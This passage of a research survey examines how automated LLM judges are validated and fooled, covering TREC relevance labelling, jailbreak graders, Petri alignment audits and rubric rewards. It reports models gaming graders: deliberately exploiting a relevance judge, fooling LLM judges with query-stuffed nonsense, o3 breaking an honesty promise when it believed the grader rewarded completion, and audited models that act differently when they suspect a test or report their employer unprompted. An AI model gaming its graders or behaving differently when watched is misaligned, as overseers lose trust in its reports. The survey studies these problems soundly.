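That is about the figure GPT-3.5 reached in 2023. But the labels reverse the order of the top three systems, so τ among those three is −1, and a researcher who used the labels to find the best system would pick the third best. Adding ten weak systems that the model ranks correctly would raise the overall τ to 0.97 without changing that choice.

Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, found a milder version of this in the UMBRELA results. The τ was 0.89 across all the systems but 0.51 among the 20 that people ranked highest, which means that UMBRELA and people ordered about a quarter of the pairs in that group differently. The system that UMBRELA ranked first was fifth by human labels. Published research usually has to beat the best existing systems, so errors among the top systems matter most.

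Any second judge would produce part of this drop, because good systems score close together and small errors reorder them. There were only 27 topics, and no second set of human labels to provide a baseline for the 0.51. Still, the drop shows that 0.89 did not indicate how well UMBRELA could identify the best system.

### Systems that contain the judge

Clarke's team deliberately caused one large error at the top of the ranking by entering a run called uwc1, which was meant to show how a participant could exploit an automatic judge. To build it, they collected the top 20 documents from 15 preliminary runs, had GPT-4o grade them with a published prompt other than UMBRELA's, and then had it compare the best ones in pairs. UMBRELA ranked the run fifth, and the human assessors ranked it 28th.

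In another experiment, the team reordered the organisers' baseline run using a model's relevance grades, and it rose from ninth to fourth when runs were ranked using human labels. The result was awkward for both sides because it showed that using a judge inside a search engine can improve the engine, which gives honest developers a reason to do it.

Clarke and Dietz then simulated all the systems reordering their results by UMBRELA's grades. They scored the reordered runs twice, once with those same grades and once with human labels. Most systems improved according to the human labels. But τ between the two rankings of systems fell to 0.63 among the top 60 and to −0.40 among the top five, where seven of the ten pairs were in opposite orders. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 with UMBRELA's labels and between 0.68 and 0.72 with human ones.

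The simulation is an extreme case, because each system used the same labels that later scored it. A real participant would have to run UMBRELA separately and might use another model. Still, the tool is public, and uwc1 did well with only a rough copy of its method. The effect resembles preference leakage, in which judges give higher scores to models trained on their output, except that here the system uses the judge, or one like it, while producing its results.

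### Nonsense labelled relevant

In *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues (2025) had nine models label 4,222 passages that NIST assessors had already judged. The better models agreed with the assessors about as well as people had agreed with each other in earlier studies. Their most common error was accepting an irrelevant passage, and those passages tended to contain the words of the query. A website owner could try to exploit this by stuffing a page with likely search terms.

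The researchers then built passages from 100 random English words and inserted the query at a random point. With a short, basic prompt, GPT-4 labelled about 26% of these passages perfectly relevant. Longer prompts reduced the error, and GPT-4o mostly avoided it. The models more often gave a passing grade to real but irrelevant passages with the query added, although usually only the lowest one. Adding a sentence that called the passage an exact answer worked less well than adding the query.

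These models are old now, and matching words influence human readers too. The more lasting finding is that measuring a judge's agreement with people can miss this weakness. Ordinary test passages contain few traps of this kind, so GPT-4 with the basic prompt had a respectable kappa even though it was among the easiest to fool. Alaofi and colleagues recommend also testing a judge with planted nonsense, much as careful employers of crowd workers include questions with known answers.

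### Why a good judge wears out

In *LLM-Judge-as-a-System* (2026), Dietz gave a version of the circularity argument that does not depend on anyone cheating. Researchers validate a judge on current systems, few of which contain such a judge. The good result encourages developers to build judges into their systems, and human assessors confirm that the systems improve. Each new system then produces more of what the judge rates as relevant. The old validation does not cover these systems, but researchers go on citing it, and eventually they may adopt a worse system because it scores better.

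The judge also becomes less able to separate the best systems. Once they have all removed the faults it can detect, their scores bunch together, even if people could still tell the systems apart. Dietz draws a comparison with BM25, a decades-old formula that ranks documents by matching words. If researchers defined the relevant documents as BM25's top 20, BM25 would get a perfect score, but nobody would conclude that it was the perfect search engine.

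Dietz thinks automatic judges work when they are independent of the systems they score, with no shared model family, prompts or training signals. She also thinks they should answer narrow questions that a person can inspect, such as whether a passage states a particular fact, instead of giving one overall grade. Scores should be based on something people made that a model could not have guessed from the query. People should retest the judge in every cycle, on current systems and with fresh labels.

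An organiser can arrange everything on that list except independence, which depends on what other people build. Keeping the prompt secret or combining several models gives limited protection, since developers can combine models too. Dietz argues that human judgment is different because developers can't build it into a search engine in the same way. Her argument holds only for labels that developers don't yet have. They can and do train on older human labels, as they do with reward models, so she has good reason to insist on fresh ones.

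### The replies, and what TREC does now

Faggioli and colleagues had anticipated two answers to the charge of circularity: the judge might be too expensive to run inside a search engine, or it might have information that the search engine lacks. Cost is a weak defence, because a search engine only has to apply the judge to the few dozen documents at the top of its list. Extra information is a stronger defence if people supply it, but if a program finds it, a search engine could find it too.

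Supporters can also point out that human labels become outdated. A new kind of search engine may return good documents that never entered the pool, and these count as irrelevant under the old labels. A model can label them in seconds. It can also cover more topics, which makes averages steadier. When the 2024 study used only nine of its 27 topics, τ fell from 0.89 to about 0.77. As with MT-Bench, though, a larger test would not remove a consistent bias.

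In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025), Dietz, Zendel and colleagues looked for common ground. One of them, Nick Craswell of Microsoft, had also worked on the Bing and UMBRELA studies. They accept that models will do much of the labelling. They ask researchers to compare individual labels as well as system rankings, because one study of chatbots found perfect agreement on the rankings but correlations as low as 0.12 on single items. They also propose that the field work together to build new test collections every year, using current systems and human judges.

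TREC has kept its assessors but gives them a smaller share of the work. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes a task with 105 long search requests, which a program wrote from clusters of real queries. NIST assessors judged documents for 22 of the requests, and only from each team's three highest-priority runs. A group of models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba also labelled documents, and the organisers published both sets of scores.

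The human and model labels put the same ten retrieval runs at the top and agreed on the first two, a better result for the models than in 2024. They disagreed on the order of 11 of the 45 pairs among those ten runs. Several of these runs were nearly tied, with the sixth to ninth within 0.003 of each other by human labels, so a second human assessor might also have reordered them. The organisers call the automatic scores a reliable substitute for human ones when ranking whole runs, but less dependable for single requests.

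Another 2025 task moved further from human judging. Its participants had to predict which of many language models would answer a question well. According to the *Overview of the TREC 2025 Million Large Language Models track* (2026), the organisers had planned for NIST assessors to label the models' answers. Instead, NIST supplied reference answers to 37 of the 50 questions, and GPT-5 graded every model's answers against them. The reference answers meet Dietz's demand for something made by people, but GPT-5's grades decided the scores.

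## Automated judges in AI safety testing

Testing whether a language model is safe involves checking its answers to requests about weapons, suicide and sexual exploitation. One experiment can produce more answers than a team of people could read, so safety researchers use AI graders, which they usually call judges, to decide whether an answer is harmful. More recently, they have also used judges to look for deception and other misconduct in long conversations.

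### Why safety researchers automated the verdict

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get an answer that a model's developer trained it to refuse. Researchers compare jailbreaks by their attack success rate, the share of attempts that get such an answer. Many early studies relied on people to decide which attempts had succeeded. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) object that human grading does not scale and keeps researchers from testing new ideas quickly. They spent $2,500 to have five people rate 1,361 answers, or about $1.84 per answer. Their automated judge could grade 3,756 answers, from a dozen attacks on 313 forbidden requests, for less than $1. Automated judges also spare people from reading the material, which was one of Anthropic's reasons for developing Constitutional AI.

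Researchers also needed success rates they could compare. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan et al., 2024) found at least nine different evaluation methods in earlier papers on automated attacks. One common rule counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no stock refusal, such as "I cannot help with that". Under this rule, changing only the length of the answers could change the success rate by up to 30%. The rule also classified only 28% of a set of random harmless paragraphs correctly, because these don't contain refusals either.

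### The HarmBench classifier

Mazeika and colleagues wrote 510 harmful requests and built a judge for most of them. They started with 600 answers labelled by people and adjusted their instructions to GPT-4 until its verdicts closely matched those labels. They then trained a smaller model, Llama 2 13B, to imitate GPT-4, because a model that anyone can download will not change or disappear without warning. In each round, they collected 10,000 to 15,000 answers, found where the two models disagreed, and retrained the smaller model on GPT-4's verdicts. An answer counted as harmful if the model being tested clearly tried to do what the user asked, even if it wrote code that didn't work, because the researchers wanted to measure a model's safeguards separately from its competence.

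The finished classifier agreed with the human labels 93.2% of the time, compared with 88.4% for GPT-4 with an earlier researcher's prompt and 69.9% for the refusal rule. The 93.2% figure is probably inflated, since the researchers had tuned GPT-4's instructions on the same 600 answers. The paper also gives no human baseline, as its appendix has only a placeholder for the rate of agreement between the human labellers.

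Mazeika and colleagues expected people to optimise attacks against the judge, so they released a second classifier for use during development and prohibited tuning on the main one. On the 600 answers, the main classifier made 41 errors and the second made 51, with 26 in common. The researchers considered the two distinct enough for the purpose, but fewer than five errors would have coincided if they had been independent. The main classifier also got wrong about half of the answers that the second got wrong, so an attack tuned on one could easily exploit the other.

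### StrongREJECT and empty jailbreaks

Souly and colleagues built their judge after trying to reproduce a published attack with a reported success rate of 43% against GPT-4. The answers they got were mostly vague or incoherent. GPT-4 had not refused, but it had not told an attacker anything useful. Their judge therefore scores usefulness as well as willingness:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

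A language model judges whether the answer is a refusal and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. A refusal scores 0. Any other answer scores the average of its two ratings, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. For example, an answer rated 4 for being specific and 2 for being convincing scores (0.75 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.5.

To validate the judge, the researchers collected answers from four models under 17 kinds of attack and used the median rating from five hired labellers as the ground truth. The table shows how several judges compared with those ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column is the Spearman correlation between each judge's ranking of the attacks and the human ranking.

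| Judge | Average score minus human score | Average error | Average error where people saw some harm | Ranking of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rule | +0.48 | 0.58 | 0.37 | −0.39 |
| GPT-4 with an earlier prompt | +0.21 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.01 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT with GPT-4o mini | +0.01 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.85 |

The refusal rule tended to rank the attacks in the wrong order. One reason, Souly and colleagues found, was that the attacks best at preventing refusals also tended to make models less capable. When the researchers applied these attacks, a model without safety training gave less useful answers, and GPT-4o did worse on ordinary exam questions.

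The new judges were much better, but their low average errors come largely from easy cases. The published figures imply that human labellers saw no harm in about three quarters of the answers. Where they did see some harm, StrongREJECT's average error was 0.20, close to a full step on the labellers' five-point scale. HarmBench and StrongREJECT also measure different things. If a model willingly writes malicious code that could never run, HarmBench counts it as a success, while StrongREJECT may give it a low score. A researcher who reports only a "success rate" therefore doesn't tell the reader which of these was measured.

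### The "coin flip" audit

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested judges on the kind of answers that attacks produce. Researchers at the Technical University of Munich, the Canadian institute Mila and the Université de Montréal ran five kinds of attack on four open models, using 100 requests from HarmBench. People then rated 6,642 of the answers from 1 to 5, with 3 or more counting as harmful. The researchers rated 2,370 themselves and hired labellers for the other 4,272. They reviewed 90 of the hired labellers' ratings and agreed with 95% of them on whether the answer was harmful.

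The paper compares human labels with the verdicts of four judges: the HarmBench classifier, Aegis-Guard, JailJudge and LlamaGuard-3. The main test used 2,746 answers, selected so that half were harmful and guessing would be right 50% of the time. The paper gives the judges' average accuracy as 57% in one place and 53% in another. The HarmBench classifier correctly judged only 45% of one model's answers to requests that involved no attack. Changing the score threshold for calling an answer harmful did not help much. Depending on the attack, JailJudge scored a randomly chosen harmful answer higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 48% to 64% of the time.

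These figures cover only answers that a version of the StrongREJECT judge had flagged as harmful. The researchers filtered the answers this way before any person saw them, because most attempts end in an obvious refusal and labelling those would have used up the budget. If a judge is right about 55% of flagged answers and 99% of the rest, and 10% of all answers are flagged, its overall accuracy is 94.6% (0.10 × 0.55 + 0.90 × 0.99), slightly above the 93.2% reported for HarmBench. The design also cannot show how many harmful answers the StrongREJECT judge missed.

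The paper reverses the percentages of harmful and harmless answers among those flagged by the StrongREJECT judge. It reports that people considered 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless, but prints the shares as 78% harmful and 22% harmless, when 1,437 is 22% of the 6,642 total. The paper also notes that ratings of 1 were the most common and ratings of 5 the rarest, which fits the counts. People therefore considered more than three quarters of the flagged answers harmless. That share partly reflects how the researchers spread their labelling across attacks and models, so it is not a general error rate for the judge.

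Even rare false flags can inflate an attack's success rate, because researchers often count an attack as successful on a request if the judge flags any of its attempts. One attack in the study made up to 10,000 attempts per request. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, and its errors are independent, 10,000 harmless answers will almost certainly produce at least one false success, compared with a 0.1% chance for a single harmless answer. In the paper's main example, the attack with the most attempts had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for false flags and the lowest afterward.

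### A more favourable comparison

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six judges on two other sets of human labels and got much better results. On 400 answers that included refusals, the HarmBench classifier was right 88.3% of the time and StrongREJECT 89.5%. The best judge, JADES, reached 92.3%. It breaks a harmful request into smaller questions and scores how well the answer covers each one. The same HarmBench classifier did badly in the "coin flip" audit, so the difference must come from the answers and how people labelled them.

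Leaving out refusals does not seem to explain the difference in accuracy, because the other set of 330 answers also had none, and StrongREJECT judged 93.0% of them correctly. People had labelled 22% of these answers harmful, the same share as in the audit. A likelier explanation is that one judge had already wrongly marked every harmless answer in the audit as harmful, and judges tend to make mistakes on the same answers. Mu also covered different attacks and models.

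A judge can have high accuracy and still raise many false alarms. On the 330 answers, a judge called JailbreakBench was right 85.5% of the time, but more than a third of the answers it called harmful were harmless. Labeling every answer harmless would have been 78% accurate. Mu also warns that each set of labels came from a paper that proposed one of the six judges, so a judge and the labels used to test it may reflect the same assumptions about what counts as success. JADES did best on both sets, including the one its developers had not made.

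### Alignment audits by model

HarmBench and StrongREJECT test whether a model complies with harmful requests. Developers also want to know whether a model will deceive its users or sabotage its work without being asked to, and this behavior may appear only in a long conversation. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a tool that uses models to search for such behavior. A researcher describes a situation in a few sentences. An auditor model plays the user and makes up the details of the situation, such as a company's emails, while the model under test responds. A judge model reads each transcript, scores it for qualities such as deception and flattery, and picks out the worst ones for people to read.

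Anthropic's main argument for Petri is that researchers need to check far more behaviour than they can test by hand. Petri lets them test a suspicion about a model with a few minutes of hands-on work. The company calls Petri's measures coarse and acknowledges that using current AI systems as auditors limits the tests, but argues that developers can hardly make progress on problems they do not measure.

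The scores now inform public claims about safety. Anthropic says it has used Petri in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. The UK government's AI Security Institute made Petri a major part of its tests for whether models would sabotage AI research. Developers publish such findings in system cards, which describe how they tested a new model.

In the first published comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall score, slightly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5. Anthropic made both the test and the winning model, which invites suspicion, and the company has since taken steps to reduce it. For Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each judged every transcript, and Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same. The company later handed the tool to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people would see its results as neutral. Meridian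 Labs' *Inspect Petri* describes the current version as a collaboration with the AI Security Institute's red team.

Three judges scored each model's 362 conversations, producing 1,086 scores per model. The extra scores reduce the influence of any one judge without adding evidence about how the model behaves. Anthropic advises readers to use the scores mainly to compare models, since the absolute numbers depend on how many scenarios invite a given kind of misconduct.

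### What people check

Anthropic's researchers read some of the transcripts, which can change how they interpret a score. When they made Petri's scenarios more realistic, several models took fewer drastic steps on their own initiative. The transcripts suggested that the models had often missed the opportunity to act because it was hidden among routine material, so the drop was not clear evidence of better behaviour.

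Comparisons between judges and people have been small. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a companion tool from Anthropic that measures how often a model shows one chosen behaviour. The researchers labelled 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. Claude Opus 4.1 matched their scores best, with a Spearman correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. With 40 transcripts, the uncertainty range for the higher figure is roughly 0.75 to 0.92. The researchers note that they had refined the judge's instructions by studying these two models' mistakes, which probably improved both models' results.

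Gupta and colleagues also used a check that needs no human scores. They secretly instructed models to behave in ten unusual ways, and Bloom could tell these models from the same models without the instructions in nine of the ten cases. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed about as often. This is good evidence that the whole procedure detects behaviour a model has been explicitly instructed to show, though a model that hides its conduct would be a harder test.

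In a later study, *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) measured one source of judge error in Petri. The team, which included staff of the AI Security Institute and Anthropic, wanted to know how often models say that they suspect a test, and labelled 65 transcripts by hand. Petri's default judge scores every quality in a single pass. A judge that scored one quality at a time matched the human labels better, so the team used it for this measure. As in the "coin flip" audit, though, the sample contained only transcripts already flagged for the behaviour, so it provides little evidence of how often a judge overlooks it.

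Some researchers set a standard before using a judge. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) required a judge of whether a model had lied to reach a kappa of at least 0.70 with human labels, with people rejecting no more than 15% of the lies it reported. The judge had to meet both conditions on two sets of 30 items, and the researchers labelled the second set only after settling the judge's instructions. Only GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 passed. In *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), people confirmed 94% of the answers that the judge called deceptive, and the judge identified 89% of the answers that people called deceptive. Both figures exclude answers that people found unclear.

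### Shared blind spots

Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. *SciIntBench* (2026) tests whether models will help with scientific misconduct. Three people labelled about 1,000 answers, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each agreed with the human majority about 91% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the two models would have disagreed on at least 16% of answers. Across the full benchmark, they disagreed on 3.7%. The samples differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the models, though built by rival companies, mostly departed from the human majority on the same answers. Some of the human verdicts may have been wrong. Agreement was lowest on requests that disguised their purpose, where the people also disagreed most with one another.

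The "coin flip" audit also found that its four judges were nearly unanimous and usually wrong on some requests. One judged 54% of answers correctly overall, but only 17% of those that the other three had all misjudged.

Agreement between models is weak validation, but researchers still use it. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) scores models for alignment with Claude Haiku 4.5 and validates those scores by having GPT-4.1-mini rate 100 of the same texts. The paper cites the MT-Bench study as a precedent for its method, but that study compared its judges with people, and this paper's validation included no human ratings.

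A judge may also share values with the model it examines, particularly if the same company trained both. In Petri's scenarios, several models tried to report their employer's wrongdoing to outsiders, sometimes when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as putting sugar in candy. Anthropic considers such reporting generally inappropriate for current AI systems, which often misread their situation. A judge with the same tendency might treat the report as good behavior and give the transcript a low score for misconduct. Clear instructions reduce this risk. Using judges from several companies also reduces it, unless they all share the tendency.

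Even a perfect judge can score only what happens in the transcript. Ahlqvist and colleagues cite earlier work in which some models voiced suspicion of a test in 17% to 21% of audits. If a model behaves well because it suspects a test, its good score may not apply to its ordinary use. Human readers would face the same problem. They could catch misconduct that the judge overlooked, but only if they also read transcripts with low scores, and Petri sends them the ones with high scores.

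## Expert rubrics applied by model graders

Safety researchers can write their own instructions for judging a jailbreak, but they usually can't say what a good answer to a medical question should contain. Since 2025, many benchmark developers have therefore had specialists write a rubric for each task. The rubric lists criteria with points or weights, and a model checks every answer against it.

### HealthBench's physicians and points

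OpenAI released HealthBench in 2025 to test how well models answer health questions. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang et al., 2025) describes it as 5,000 clinical conversations with about 48,000 criteria written by clinicians. A GPT-4 model marks which criteria an answer meets.

Each criterion carries points, which are positive for something the answer should do and negative for something it should not. The score for one answer is

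score = points for all criteria met / total of the positive points

Suppose a rubric gives 8, 5 and 2 points for good features and subtracts 6 for recommending a dangerous dose. An answer that earns the 8 and the 5 but also recommends the dose scores (8 + 5 − 6) / 15, or about 0.47. The benchmark averages these scores over the conversations. Unlike a single mark from 1 to 10, a rubric score shows which criteria an answer lost points on.

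OpenAI compared the grader's verdicts with physicians' verdicts, using a measure called macro F1. For the verdict "met", precision is the share of the grader's "met" verdicts that the physician shares, and recall is the share of the physician's "met" verdicts that the grader also gives. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 for "met" and the F1 for "not met". Like kappa, it is low for a grader that always chooses the more common verdict. If 80% of criteria are met, a grader that always answers "met" has a macro F1 of 0.44.

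*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports macro F1 scores of 0.572 to 0.706 between the model and physicians, and 0.569 to 0.730 between one physician and another. The model therefore agreed with a physician about as well as a second physician did. But coin flips would score about 0.5 if half the criteria were met, so at the lower end the physicians barely agreed with one another. The review reports a similar pattern for MedHELM, another medical benchmark. Its panel of models reached an intraclass correlation, a measure of how closely raters' scores match, of 0.47 with clinicians, while clinicians reached 0.43 with each other.

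Li and colleagues see such disagreement among experts as limiting what a grader can achieve. The disagreement also makes the human standard easy for a model to match. The comparison covers only whether an answer meets a criterion, so if the physicians who wrote a rubric forgot a danger, neither the model nor a second physician applying the same rubric would deduct points for it.

### PaperBench and a test for its judge

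OpenAI's *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) used longer rubrics. It asked AI agents to reproduce 20 machine learning papers by writing the code from scratch. Each rubric took several weeks to write, with help from one of the paper's original authors. The rubric is a tree that starts with the requirement that the agent has reproduced the paper's main contributions, then divides this into narrower requirements. The 20 trees end in 8,316 requirements, each small enough for an expert to check in under 15 minutes.

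The judge passes or fails each of these, and each branch's score is the weighted average of the scores directly below it. If a branch with weight 2 scores 0.5 and its neighbour with weight 1 scores 0.2, the branch above them scores (2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.2) / 3 = 0.4. The researchers run each agent's code on a fresh machine before grading, so the judge can look at results as well as code. A cheaper version of the benchmark skips this step and grades only the code. For OpenAI's o1 model, scores on the two versions had a correlation of just 0.48.

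An expert can need tens of hours to grade one attempt, so Starace and colleagues used a model. For each requirement, it receives the paper, the rubric and the ten files it considers most relevant. To test this judge, they graded partial reproductions of five papers by hand and treated their own grades as ground truth:

| Model used as judge | Accuracy | F1 | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 48% | 0.49 | $0 |
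| GPT-4o mini | 63% | 0.59 | $8 |
| GPT-4o | 74% | 0.73 | $120 |
| o1-mini | 81% | 0.78 | $72 |
| o3-mini | 83% | 0.83 | $66 |
| o1 | 84% | 0.84 | $830 |

PaperBench uses o3-mini as its judge and calls it "a reasonable stand-in for a human judge", though the paper says it is less accurate than an expert and may not give the same grades twice. PaperBench also released the human grades so that other developers can test a new judge before relying on it.

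A 17% error rate can distort a score, or the errors can cancel out, depending on their direction. If the judge got 17% of both met and unmet requirements wrong, an attempt that met 20% of its requirements would score about 30% (0.20 × 0.83 + 0.80 × 0.17). PaperBench's results suggest that the judge was not this generous to weak attempts, because GPT-4o averaged only 4.1% as an agent. The judge could still be too generous to stronger attempts, and five papers are a small sample for checking this. Starace and colleagues also left testing the judge on submissions designed to fool it for later. They did hide the rubric from the agents, which makes it harder to write code just to satisfy the criteria.

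### GDPval and its optional grader

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), also at OpenAI, relied on human graders for the main result of *GDPval*. They collected 1,320 tasks, such as preparing a slide deck or a spreadsheet, from professionals in 44 occupations. The tasks would take an expert seven hours on average. For a public set of 220 tasks, experts in each occupation compared the models' work with a professional's, with neither labeled. Each model attempted every task three times and three experts graded each attempt, giving 1,980 comparisons per model. Each comparison took over an hour on average.

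The experts rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the professional's on 47.6% of the tasks. They may sometimes have guessed which model they were grading, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

Patwardhan and colleagues also trained a model to imitate the experts' comparisons and made it available online. It agreed with experts 66% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, a gap the researchers describe as "only 5%". If the graders had only two choices, guessing would give 50% agreement, so the automated grader would beat chance by 16 points and the experts by 21, making its margin about three quarters of theirs. The grader can't handle every task in the public set. Patwardhan and colleagues offer it to researchers who can't afford experts, but they still recommend expert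 comparison. The study's published win rates came from people, so the automated grader did not serve as ground truth there, but it would for an outside developer who reported only its results.

### How medical and legal researchers validate graders

Few medical researchers have done as much checking as OpenAI did for HealthBench, which involved 262 physicians. Li and colleagues reviewed 49 studies, published up to January 2026, that used AI graders in healthcare. Thirteen used no human experts to validate the grader, and the other 36 used a median of three. Unless those thirteen studies checked the grader some other way, they treated its grades as ground truth.

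Thirty-six of the 49 studies also reported no tests for bias. Three tested for position bias, and one for a preference for longer answers. Twenty-seven studies used only GPT models as judges. Li and colleagues warn that such judges may share gaps in medical knowledge with the GPT models they grade.

Model graders agreed with experts more closely on structured clinical documentation (0.82 to 0.93) than on complex reasoning (0.47 to 0.71). The studies used different measures of agreement, so these ranges are only roughly comparable, but Bavaresco also found that agreement varied by task.

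Nagl (2026) examined similar evidence for law in *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges*. He concluded that a rubric written for the specific question raises agreement between a model and human graders more than anything else. But he found that studies measure this agreement against different human standards and rarely report how well the human graders agree with each other.

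One of his examples shows why this matters. In a 1968 study, 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. On a scale where 1 means perfectly consistent, a single professor's grades had a reliability of 0.58 and the average of all 17 had a reliability of 0.96. A standard formula connects the two. If r is the reliability of one grader, the average of n graders has a reliability of

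n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r) = 17 × 0.58 / (1 + 16 × 0.58) ≈ 0.96

Even a perfect grader's correlation with the professors' grades can't exceed the square root of those grades' reliability, assuming the professors' errors are independent. This limit is 0.76 for one professor and 0.98 for the average of 17. Two studies could therefore report very different correlations for the same model just because one averaged grades from more professors.

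In legal exams, German law forbids examiners from marking a solution wrong if it is defensible and the student argues it consistently, even if the examiner expected a different one. A grader using a rubric built around the expected solution could mark such an answer wrong, and agreement figures can hide this problem. Nagl found no study that tested an automatic grader on such answers. Human graders are not a firm standard either. When 15 or 16 graders marked each of 15 German practice exams, using a model solution but no point scheme, the highest and lowest grades for an exam were 6.47 points apart on average, on a scale of 0 to 18.

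Nagl thinks rubrics are still the best basis for automatic grading, because a student can see the standard and dispute how the grader applied it. He considers the evidence good enough for practice feedback and benchmarks. When a grade counts, he would let the model assist but require an examiner to read every script.

### Turning a rubric into a reward

Developers also train models on rubric scores. Much recent training uses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer, for example by running tests on code or comparing a number with the known solution. Many goals have no such check. *Research Update* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, gives the example of documentation, whose quality is hard to test automatically.

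Gunjal and colleagues, at Scale AI, tried to fill this gap with rubrics. They gave each training question between 7 and 20 criteria labelled essential, important, optional or pitfall. In one version of their method, a judge model decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is

reward = Σ(wⱼ × cⱼ) / Σwⱼ

where cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 otherwise, and wⱼ is its weight. Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.9. Gunjal and colleagues say they word pitfalls positively, so that an answer earns the 0.9 by avoiding the mistake. If a rubric had a single criterion that a program could check, this would be the same as a verifiable reward.

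One of their medical questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a man with severely acidic blood. A formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends about 150 in the first four hours, because correcting the acidity too quickly is dangerous. The rubric has two essential criteria, three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall, with a total weight of 5.3. Suppose an answer uses the right formula and the patient's data but recommends all 780 units at once. It could still score 1.7 (1.0 + 0.7) out of 5.3, for a reward of 0.32. The weighted sum gives partial credit for good working even when the conclusion could hurt someone.

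The wording of the pitfall in this example is also a problem, because "Does not mention the risks" of rapid overcorrection describes the mistake itself. With a positive weight, the item would lead a judge that took it literally to reward an answer for leaving out the warning.

In the other version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one score from 1 to 10, so nobody has to choose numerical weights. This version worked better overall. Gunjal and colleagues consider fixed weights easier to interpret but brittle and hard to tune.

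They used both versions to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Compared with a judge that gave marks from 1 to 10 without a rubric, the best version raised scores by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. These are relative gains, not percentage points. A separate experiment trained models on some of HealthBench's conversations and tested them on 1,000 others:

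| Source of the training reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Mark from 1 to 10, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Mark from 1 to 10, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubric by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Most of the improvement over the plain mark came with the reference answer, even without a rubric. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric method significantly outperformed marks based on a reference answer, but the difference in their table is only 0.3 points. Rubrics written by physicians did about as well as those a model wrote from a reference answer. Models also wrote the rubrics for the paper's main experiments, so experts contributed at most the reference answers, some of which may have come from stronger models.

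The HealthBench gains are also weak evidence because GPT-4o mini both supplied the reward during training and graded the trained models on HealthBench. If it tends to accept a vague mention as meeting a criterion, a model could learn to write vague mentions and score well on the test too. The science test had answer keys, so its smaller gain is better evidence of real improvement.

A fixed list of generic criteria, such as whether the answer is concise, did worse than rubrics written for each question because it missed what each question required. In one test, removing the pitfall criteria did not change the score, and removing the importance labels raised it slightly, from 37.2% to 38.8%. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that writing useful pitfall criteria requires a specialist who can predict the model's worst mistakes. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a 2026 survey of rubrics,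 reports that combining rubric rewards with verifiable rewards worked better than using either alone. The combination would limit the damage from a lenient judge on questions with known answers, but not on open-ended questions, where developers most need rubrics.

### Models that learn what the grader wants

A rubric describes what its writers want, but training rewards whatever the grader accepts. Optimising hard against a grader can exploit its errors, as with the reward models in OpenAI's earlier experiments. A model could also learn a more general strategy of working out what the grader will reward and doing that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026).

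A model that tries to satisfy its grader is hard to detect because it behaves just like one that tries to satisfy its developers, as long as the grader rewards what the developers intended. Højmark and colleagues separated the two by changing what a model believed. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents describing a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty. They trained a second copy on documents that reversed these preferences. If the first copy then favoured finishing the task over honesty more than the second did, the grader was influencing the copies more than the leaders were. The researchers used training because a capable model might disbelieve preferences stated in its prompt or recognise a test.

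They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of one training run, which aimed at improving capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised its supervisor to be honest and could finish a coding task only by breaking the promise:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
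|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

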